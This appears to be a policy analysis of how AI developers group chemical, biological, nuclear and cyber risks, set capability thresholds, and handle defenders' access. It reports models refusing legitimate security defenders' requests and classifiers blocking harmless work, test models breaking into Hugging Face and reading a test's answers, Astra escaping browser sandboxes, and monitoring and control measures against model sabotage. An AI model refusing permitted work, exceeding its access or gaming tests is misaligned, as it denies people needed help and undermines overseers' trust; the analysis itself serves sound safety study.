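In 2023, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy for the most serious risks from its models, tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as one category. Other companies used similar groups. Raman, Madkour and colleagues, in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (February 2025), described "relative consensus" on the main risks and found that the frameworks from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all covered a model's ability to help develop CBRN weapons.

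OpenAI split the group two months later in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Biological and chemical capabilities are together one of three tracked categories, which the company measures before each major release. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list of research categories, which it studies and reviews from time to time.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with the tools of 2021, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI doesn't say which of these criteria nuclear weapons fail. Its explanation is mainly about measurement, since much of the necessary expertise is classified and the company can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cites physical barriers, such as access to the fissile material needed for a nuclear explosion.

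OpenAI considers nuclear risks likely to be substantially more severe than radiological ones and gives them priority in its research, so severity was evidently not its reason for separating the weapons. It still builds safeguards against high-risk questions about making nuclear and radiological weapons, and tests whether its models refuse to answer them. The company therefore kept one rule for what its models may say about all four kinds of weapon, and separated them only when measuring the models' capabilities.

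OpenAI builds safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons, but it prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more damage. It then uses the results to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold for the combined category. If models become dangerous in biology first, the main drawback is that chemists face safeguards earlier than necessary. If a model became dangerous in chemistry first, the tests could miss it. The greater damage biological weapons could do is a good reason to test biology first, but it isn't evidence that a model's biology scores predict its ability in chemistry.

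OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet its obligations under Californian and European rules, again groups all four weapons together. It covers the risk of CBRN attacks or accidents and sorts models into three tiers. Tier 2 is for models that can help novices create known biological or chemical threats. Tier 3 is for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat (the example given is a biological agent) or could carry out the whole process for a biological threat without human help. Although the heading includes nuclear and radiological weapons, ability with those alone would not put a model in tier 2.

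OpenAI explains in the same document that it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, and it repeats its reasons for not assessing nuclear weapons in the same way. But someone who read only the list of risks would think the company had thresholds for all four kinds of weapon.

Anthropic made a similar change with less explanation. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, listed CBRN weapons as one of two key thresholds. In March 2025 the company added another CBRN threshold, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

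Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has two thresholds for weapons, both of them chemical and biological:

- **Non-novel weapons.** The model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
- **Novel weapons.** The model can stand in for rare human experts, so that a well-funded team could develop a new weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

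Anthropic doesn't mention nuclear or radiological weapons in these thresholds and gives no reason for leaving them out. A separate threshold, for automated research, mentions weapons development as one of several fields in which very fast progress could be dangerous, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research under that threshold. The policy also allows the company to assess other threats in its regular risk reports, so it could still assess nuclear risk there.

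Separating known weapons from new ones distinguishes threats that splitting by weapon type would group together. A student who wants to copy a known weapon needs different help from a funded team that wants to invent one, and a model might provide one kind of help long before the other. Because the likely attackers differ, the tests need different participants and the safeguards have to resist different people.

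Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a separate document for regulators. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported its release on 19 December, shortly before the Californian law took effect. Anthropic said at the time that the document covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains its voluntary policy and may differ from what the law requires.

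Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework began in May 2024 with a category for biosecurity, which the company replaced with the broader category of CBRN in February 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also treats CBRN as one risk, alongside cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Document | Weapons in the heading | Nuclear and radiological risk |
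|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, 2023 | All four | Tracked with the others |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical | Moved to research, with reasons |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | All four | Named, but absent from the two upper tiers |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 | All four | Covered by the CBRN threshold |
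| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Chemical and biological | Not named, no reason given |

Regulators understandably prefer the broad category because a law that listed only biological weapons would need amending as soon as AI made another kind easier to build. But a company can then meet a requirement to address CBRN risk while setting detailed thresholds for only two of the four kinds of weapon.

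### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

Which weapons belong in the group also depends on how much harm a policy is meant to prevent. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition in OpenAI's framework for regulators includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events comparable to the COVID-19 pandemic, or worse.

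If the threshold is 50 deaths, all four types of weapon clearly qualify. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killed fewer people than that, but a worse attack of the same kind could kill more. If the threshold is harm on the scale of COVID-19, it is hard to see how a chemical weapon could qualify, since its effects don't spread from person to person. In practice, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is therefore likely to be about biological ones.

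This partly explains why the companies' own policies differ from the documents for regulators. A company that worries mainly about millions of deaths has good reason to concentrate on biology, while a legislator who also wants to prevent 50 deaths needs the longer list. A test designed for one of these purposes shouldn't count as evidence for the other.

### What happened when researchers tested all four

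Most of the experimental evidence concerns biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early controlled trials did too. In one of them, the research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability, though the models dated from the summer of 2023. The laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues also concerned biology, with novices working on tasks related to making a virus. A company that bases a CBRN threshold on such work has measured only the biological part.

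Gupta and colleagues, most of them from Amazon, published their framework in July 2026 to make tests of different weapons comparable. They ask researchers to decide before a study begins who counts as a non-expert, which kinds of attack the study covers, and how much improvement over public tools counts as material uplift. Their own study covered attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties.

The definition of a non-expert had to vary by field. Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological parts of the study needed at least one relevant college-level course, while those in the nuclear part needed none. A single standard would have meant something different in each field, because many more people have studied some chemistry than have studied radiation.

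The researchers divided participants into three groups. One planned with only a search engine, another planned with an AI model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This separates uplift in creating a plan from uplift in improving one, which a single comparison would mix up. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group each came from.

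Some of the AI-assisted plans received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, so a biology test would have missed it. Radiological weapons are one of the two kinds that OpenAI no longer tracks and that Anthropic's thresholds leave out.

The study tested one company's model before release, and Amazon used the findings to decide on safeguards. It graded plans, not attacks. Since access to material is the main barrier to a radiological weapon, a better plan may bring someone only a little closer to having one. The study confirmed no uplift for the other three weapons, but it could have missed a modest effect. The result needs repeating with other companies' models, but it already shows that developers shouldn't assume biology will always be the first area to show warning signs.

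### Can a rare danger go unwatched?

If a developer stops tracking a danger, nobody may notice when it grows. Biological weapons may well deserve most of the attention, but a developer that tests only biology before each release won't learn whether the next model is more capable in other areas. Difficulty in measuring a danger is also a weak reason to stop tracking it, because that difficulty makes the developer less certain that the risk is low.

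Keeping a weapon in a category's name doesn't protect anyone if no test covers that weapon. When OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its research list, it at least made the gap in testing visible, which a CBRN score based on biology would not have done.

Monitoring conversations, as Anthropic's nuclear classifier does, lets a company watch for a danger for which it has no capability threshold. Monitoring shows what users are asking for, but a company needs capability tests to find out what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. For nuclear weapons, those tests require help from a government. Anthropic's work with the NNSA began with assessments of its models in 2024, so the secrecy that OpenAI cites makes such testing difficult but not impossible.

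OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological risks to the research list together, though its reasons are almost entirely about nuclear weapons. Classified designs, fissile material and ballistics have little bearing on radiological weapons, which the company calls "related but distinct". The study by Gupta and colleagues suggests that researchers can measure at least part of the radiological risk.

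## Does cyber misuse need different rules from weapons misuse?

Most cyber misuse needs different rules from weapons misuse, because a chatbot that refuses to explain how a cyberattack works hinders the people trying to stop it. Refusing to explain how to produce a nerve agent inconveniences very few people. Rules like those for weapons fit better when a cyberattack could cause physical damage or when nobody can fix the flaw it exploits in time.

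Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. A programmer has to find a flaw before fixing it, just as an intruder has to find it before using it. After a break-in, investigators have to read the intruder's commands to learn what happened. Companies also hire penetration testers, who try to break into a system with the owner's permission. Their commands can look exactly like a criminal's, and a chatbot has no access to the contract that gives them permission.

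Programmers can also repair software once they know about a flaw, which makes knowledge of the flaw less dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. An attacker who used a model to find it before other tools could detect it would have gained a serious advantage. Today the model's help would add nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw. Instructions for producing a dangerous virus remain a threat for much longer, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far more time than updating a program.

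Under the formula for intervention thresholds, a chatbot should refuse at a lower chance of misuse when the potential harm is greater. Suppose that refusing a legitimate user does 1 unit of harm in either field, helping a cyberattacker does 19, and helping someone start a pandemic does 999,999. The chatbot should then refuse a security question if the chance of misuse is above 5%, and a question about viruses if it is above one in a million. If 1% of the people asking each question are malicious, it should answer the security question and refuse the virus question. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic reasoned similarly when it accepted many false alarms in biology because misuse there could be catastrophic.

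### When repair comes too late

A security update protects a computer only after someone installs it. Hospitals and factories may delay updates because they can't easily stop their machines, and some old equipment no longer receives updates. Attackers can also study an update to learn about the flaw it fixes, so the days after its release can be especially dangerous for anyone who hasn't installed it.

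AI is increasing the number of security fixes that organisations need to install. In a speech reported in Martin's (2026) *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that developers of the Linux kernel fixed more than a thousand flaws in October 2026. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC advised organisations on 1 December to install fixes within hours, after two AI models completed the hardest hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute had built. Many organisations will struggle to install them that quickly.

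Cyberattacks also scale more easily than most weapons. An attacker can run the same program against thousands of networks with little extra work, whereas a chemical attack needs more material for every target. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the NCSC's Dave Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first. One reason is that automated defences aren't yet reliable enough to run alone. A malfunctioning defence could shut down a hospital's computers, while an automated attack that goes wrong usually just fails.

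These are strong reasons to refuse help with sabotaging a power grid or a water supply, which Anthropic's classifiers aim to block for all users of its public models. The same reasons apply much less to finding security flaws. If repairs are slow to reach everyone, defenders benefit even more from finding a flaw early.

### Four kinds of cyber misuse

"Cyber misuse" covers at least four activities, and the costs of refusing and of helping differ for each.

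| Activity | Who asks legitimately | What a refusal costs | What help costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraud and phishing** | Fraud investigators, staff trainers, people who have received a suspicious message | Usually little, unless the person needs to know whether a message is a scam | More convincing scams, sent to more people in more languages |
| **Finding flaws** | Programmers, volunteers who maintain free software, security researchers | The flaw stays open until somebody else finds it | An attacker may find the flaw before the owner does |
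| **Building malicious software** | Few people need to write it; many need to analyse it | Little for writing; for analysis, an infection may continue | A working tool that criminals can copy and reuse |
| **Running intrusions** | Penetration testers and companies' own testing teams | Fewer tests, or tests with weaker tools | A real break-in, possibly at many organisations at once |

Fraud has the least to do with software, since a scam can succeed without exploiting a technical flaw. A software update may therefore not protect the victim, and a detector trained on hacking could miss a fraudulent email that contains no technical language. Anthropic leaves fraud and scams out of its cyber classifiers unless they involve malicious software or another technical element. A chatbot can meet most legitimate needs without writing a usable scam, for example by explaining the warning signs in a message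 or giving staff a clearly labelled example.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model may look for flaws in source code, which programmers write and can read, but not in compiled programs, the machine-readable versions that customers usually receive. The company reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. The rule is imperfect because anyone can read the source code of open-source software, and a hospital that buys closed software may have only the compiled version to check.

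Anthropic also tries to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find. This applies the idea of uplift, since an attacker gains little from a model if a free one would do the same job. An unacceptable request can therefore become acceptable when competitors' models improve, so the company has to keep testing those models as well as its own.

Safety systems should block requests to write malicious software but allow requests to analyze it or recover from it. A single category would treat helping a criminal write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, the same as helping a hospital recover from it. Anthropic prohibits writing malicious software and classes analyzing what it does as benign, but its classifiers don't separate the two cleanly. In October 2026, Anthropic still warned ordinary users that its safeguards might interrupt this analysis.

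Anthropic mainly classifies requests by how likely they are to do harm and whether attackers or defenders gain more, rather than by activity. Its categories are prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Penetration testing is high-risk dual use, a category the company blocks on its public models because it can't tell who has permission. These categories are more useful than grouping by subject, because the requests in each one have a similar balance of harm and benefit.

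### How often do models refuse defenders?

The best measurement comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2,390 requests from America's National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, because the students' assignment was to defend the systems. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024.

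The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Rates also varied by task:

- **System hardening**, which means changing settings to make a break-in more difficult: 43.8%.
- **Analysing malicious software:** 34.3%.
- **Assessing flaws:** 22.7%.
- **Responding to an incident:** 18.9%.
- **Reading activity logs:** 0%.

Besides outright refusals, these figures include vague answers and advice to consult a professional, which Campbell and colleagues detected by searching for typical phrases. A student who got a vague answer may still have learned something from it.

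The AI models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" (a way of using a flaw to attack), compared with 11.2% of other requests. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but the students wrote their own requests, and those who used such words may have been asking for riskier things. A statistical model that used the overall meaning of a request predicted refusals far better than one that used only these words and claims of permission. This suggests the AI models were reacting to a general resemblance to attacks, not just to particular words.

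Students who mentioned that they had permission got more refusals (21.8% compared with 11.6%). When the researchers removed these statements, the rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Part of the drop may come from trying again, because the researchers rephrased requests that a model had already refused, and models don't always give the same answer twice. Campbell and colleagues also report a 50% refusal rate for requests that contained both a claim of permission and a suspicious word. Judging by their other percentages, there were only about ten such requests, which is too few for a reliable rate.

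Models may discount claims of permission because attackers make them too. Newer models can also accept these claims too readily. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, accepted unverifiable claims of permission somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5 did. Neither tendency solves the problem, because a claim in a chat can't prove that someone owns a system.

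Refusals have also affected a real investigation. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and read the answers to a hacking test. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's security team asked Claude Opus and Fable to analyse the attack, but safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The team then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that this kept the attack data and stolen passwords in-house, which would be a good reason to use such a model even if no other model refused.

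Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that defenders can't have tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an attack. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, puts some of the blame on Hugging Face because it apparently hadn't applied to Anthropic's programme for verified defenders. That criticism is fair for a company with its own security team, but a small business may not know such a programme exists until it is under attack.

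### The cost of a wide safety margin

The models in the student competition were trained to refuse. Developers now also use classifiers, which can cause many more false alarms if set cautiously. Anthropic screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic with a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity. A second, more capable model then examines whatever the detector flags as related to security and helps decide whether to block it.

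When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a safety margin and says the margin was much larger than for any earlier model. On most of Anthropic's products, a blocked request goes to an older, weaker model instead of getting no answer. This makes a false alarm less disruptive, though the older model may fail at the difficult work a defender wanted the newer one for.

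Security researchers soon complained. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that routine work on incidents and evidence went to the weaker model during his early tests. A month earlier, a newsletter writer at AppSec Santa (2026) had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to explain a malicious program that was targeting Claude Code itself. He wanted to understand the attack, but the tool refused and gave him a link to Anthropic's programme for verified defenders.

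Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards would interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions, according to The Hacker News (2026). That figure doesn't show how often defenders met a false alarm, because it includes correct blocks and covers everyone who uses the model. If one session in 20 concerned security, a classifier that blocked all of them would interrupt 5% of sessions overall. In an informal test from the same month, seconds0 found that the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions. That result doesn't measure the effect on defenders either, because not all the questions were about security, but it shows that the margin extended well beyond dangerous requests.

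Later models have narrower margins. Anthropic expected Opus 5, released in July, to have about 85% fewer interruptions than Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek. Mowshowitz reports that the share of tasks that set off the classifiers on one programming test fell from 42% with Fable 5 to 5% with Opus 5, while resistance to deliberate attempts to bypass the safeguards changed little. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers as strong as before. Many of the earlier false alarms therefore seem to have been avoidable, although Anthropic could learn that only by improving its classifiers after the launch.

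A government can impose a much wider margin than any company. Three days after Fable 5's release, the United States restricted exports of it because Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) describes an open letter in which about 100 security leaders argued that the restriction disarmed defenders. Anthropic then found in its own tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

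Google's generative AI policy bans phishing and malicious software but allows exceptions for purposes such as education and science. The company is also working with Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft on a shared scale for rating how serious it is when someone gets past a model's safeguards. Such a scale might have helped in June, because a method scores low on it if weaker models can already produce the same results.

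### What attackers use instead

Attackers don't need the best models to do damage. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The agency attributes much of this to automated hacking tools combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Security professionals originally built the tools for authorised testing. None of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, and the agency thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen.

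This supports the complaint that strict safeguards burden defenders more than attackers, who can switch to an open model that refuses nothing. But the NCSC's report doesn't show the safeguards are useless. Attackers might have done more harm with the strongest models, and attacks the safeguards prevented don't appear in any report. The market in resold access also suggests that some attackers still find commercial models worth paying for.

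The attacks show that refusals alone can't protect organisations with old flaws they haven't fixed. A chatbot can help a small company find and fix the kind of weakness these attackers are using, such as a forgotten password or an exposed server. If the chatbot refuses because the company's question mentions an attack, the weakness stays in place.

### Who counts as a defender?

Under verified access, a developer checks who users are and then refuses fewer of their requests. The developer uses evidence such as a company registration or a professional certificate, rather than relying on what users say in the chat. This approach suits security work fairly well because many defenders have employers, public records of their work and written permission for their tests.

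In April 2026, OpenAI expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses legitimate security work less often, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. When it introduced the programme, OpenAI said approved users still weren't allowed to steal data, create malicious software or test systems without permission.

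Access to the strongest models is more restricted. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work, to selected members of the Daybreak Red programme. The model built working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

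Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
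| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations only, up to 25 users | None |

The levels let Anthropic demand more evidence for more dangerous work. A small testing company that applies for Red Team Access without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic bans some uses at every level, including extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Approval for security work doesn't remove the safeguards for biology. Anthropic also offers verified access to life scientists, through a separate programme with its own evidence requirements.

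These checks help tell defenders from attackers, but they also require companies to decide whom to trust. An approved tester could still attack a system without permission, and a criminal could steal an approved account. Anthropic therefore requires secure logins and normally keeps records of what approved users do. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* accepts that the company's checks won't prevent all misuse.

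The opposite mistake is to turn away a real defender who has the wrong kind of evidence. New companies, self-taught researchers and volunteers are the most likely to lack certificates or clients who will vouch for them. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that restricted access protects companies that can afford it, while the volunteers who maintain those companies' software may have to face AI-assisted attacks without the same help. Anthropic partly answers this objection by letting individual maintainers apply for Defense Access, but they can't apply for the higher levels, even if they need to build an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious.

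Developers can avoid some of these decisions by giving people a model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's code with a Mythos model and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, which a person has to approve. The customer can't tell the model to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software. Google DeepMind's CodeMender, introduced in October 2025, similarly writes repairs for open-source projects, which researchers check before submitting. This approach works much better for finding and fixing flaws than for penetration testing or investigating a break-in, where the defender has to decide what to try next.

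Governments also increasingly help decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, which makes sense when the applicant is an American bank or power grid operator. A foreign bank or grid operator would need approval from a government that may not share its country's interests.

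## What goes wrong when one threshold stands for several dangers?

When one threshold stands for several dangers, a developer may add safeguards that suit only one of them, or restrict a model more than the real danger requires. A capability threshold works in four steps. Researchers test a model, people judge what the results mean, a finding that the model has reached the threshold triggers an obligation, and the developer adds safeguards. The third step can treat different dangers as one if any of several abilities puts a model at the same level. The fourth step can do so if a level requires the same safeguards whichever ability the model has.

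### From a test score to a safeguard

OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, show how much judgement goes into the decision. OpenAI used four tests to check whether Astra could give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and compared each result with a target score based on human experts' performance. Astra scored 56% on questions about laboratory work with viruses, above the target of 31%, but 41% on correcting errors in published laboratory procedures, below the target of 54%.

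The result of another test depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra scored 63%, below the target of 80%, but it had declined many questions it might have been able to answer. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%. That put Astra above the target on three of the four tests, and OpenAI assigned it the High level as a precaution. OpenAI said laboratory studies with people might still change this conclusion.

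An internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews such results. It can conclude that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. The company's top management makes the final decision.

### Two triggers for the same level

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, merged dangers at both steps. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the American biosafety levels, under which laboratories handle more dangerous germs with stricter precautions. A model could reach the third level, ASL-3, in either of two ways:

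- **Misuse.** Access to the model would substantially increase the risk that someone deliberately causes a catastrophe.
- **Autonomy.** The model shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks.

Either danger triggered the same requirements. Anthropic would have to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves, limit its own staff's access, build strong protections against misuse and have experts attack the model before release. The security measures suit both dangers, because a thief can strip a stolen model of its safeguards and a model that can copy itself must be contained. But filters that stop users from asking about weapons do very little about a model that acts on its own.

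The comparison with biosafety was also weaker than it seemed. Laboratories set precautions for germs they have already studied, while the higher ASLs described systems that nobody had built, as Anthropic acknowledged. A laboratory can also choose a level for each germ, but a single model may be dangerous in biology and harmless in hacking, and a company can't store those two abilities separately.

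In October 2024, Anthropic separated the dangers by giving each capability threshold its own required safeguards. An AI Safety Level (ASL) now meant a set of safeguards rather than a class of models. Anthropic also changed the autonomy trigger to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it had concluded that abilities at that level wouldn't justify ASL-3 safeguards. Under the original policy, a model that passed the autonomy tasks would have needed all the ASL-3 safeguards anyway.

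In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each new level before building models at the level below. It explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". By May 2025, Anthropic had these rules:

| Ability | What it required |
|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use CBRN weapons | ASL-3 security and ASL-3 limits on what users can get from the model |
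| Doing all the work of an entry-level AI researcher | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from a model with the wrong goals are acceptably low |
| Sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks | No threshold yet, only continuing assessment |

The cyber row had no threshold partly because the same abilities might help defenders. The middle row still shows some of the old bundling. Anthropic wrote that month that the main danger from automated research was sabotage by the model inside the company, which generally doesn't depend on anyone stealing the weights, but the policy still required protection against theft. That protection may be worth having because a thief could use the model to speed up research elsewhere, but it does little to prevent sabotage.

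Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now uses ASLs only to describe protections it already has, because it found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". For each of four thresholds, the policy describes what a developer should be able to argue convincingly. The argument for the chemical and biological weapons thresholds concerns threats from users and thieves. For AI systems with wide access to sensitive work, it concerns sabotage by the system. For automated research, it also has to cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. A single level would be hard to define in a way that expressed these differences.

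### What ASL-3 covered when Anthropic switched it on

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The company hadn't established that the model needed them, but Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) therefore describes the step as a precaution. Anthropic's policy also required the protections, since the company had to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show that the model was well below the threshold.

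The protections had two parts, which differed greatly in breadth. The security part consisted of more than 100 controls on the weights, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. A model's weights are so large that a slow connection gives staff time to notice a theft. These controls work whatever the thief wants the model for, so using the same ones for several dangers has no downside.

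The limits on users were much narrower. Anthropic aimed them at long chains of help with CBRN weapons, not at unrelated misuse or single facts that anyone can look up. According to a footnote in the full report, the classifiers that screened conversations in real time covered only biological weapons at first, while the company considered extending them to other CBRN threats.

It was reasonable to start with biology because biological weapons depend so much on knowledge. The model was also still trained to refuse dangerous questions about all four kinds of weapon. But a customer who heard only that Opus 4 had "ASL-3 protections" could easily have thought that the new filters also covered nerve agents or hacking.

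The narrow scope of the ASL-3 restrictions probably made the precaution easier to take. If they had covered every dangerous subject, Anthropic would have given up a lot to protect a model that might not need it, and would have had a stronger reason to wait for proof that it did.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets two levels for each of the three areas it tracks. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical when it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025 because it had not used them in its work.

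| Area | Safeguards required at High | Safeguards required at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security; protection against misuse before release | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
| Cybersecurity | Security; protection against misuse before release; protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | The same |
| AI self-improvement | Security | The same |

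At the High threshold, the safeguards differ with the danger. At the Critical threshold, all three areas had the same instruction to halt development, as a placeholder until OpenAI wrote its standards. A halt suits self-improvement well, because that danger can arise inside the company before any release. It suits weapons less well, because most people who might misuse a model can't reach it until its release, though someone could steal it earlier.

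*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't worked out how to respond to models rated Critical. It also noted that cybersecurity was the only area in which reaching a threshold triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Limiting the requirement to cybersecurity is odd, because a model that improves itself seems at least as likely to need those safeguards.

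Separate levels let OpenAI describe Astra much more precisely than one overall rating could. The company rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. A single rating based on the worst area would have been Critical, and biologists and AI researchers would have learned nothing from it about the dangers in their own fields.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

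OpenAI had to act on its placeholder in August 2026. It had already slowed its work after models it was testing broke into Hugging Face in July. Astra was not one of those models. OpenAI first stopped its models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then allowed some of this again under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

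On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically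 over cyber concerns.

On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it trained at a smaller scale and checked its safeguards. Detectors now monitored the model's internal activity and passed anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If these found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

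The big run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later but limited its most advanced security functions to a small group of testers.

OpenAI's rating was cautious given the mixed evidence. In one test, Astra broke out of a web browser's protections after 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to break out of the official version. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. But the security company Irregular, which tested Astra independently, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have argued from these results that Astra fell short of "many" hardened systems, but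 it chose not to.

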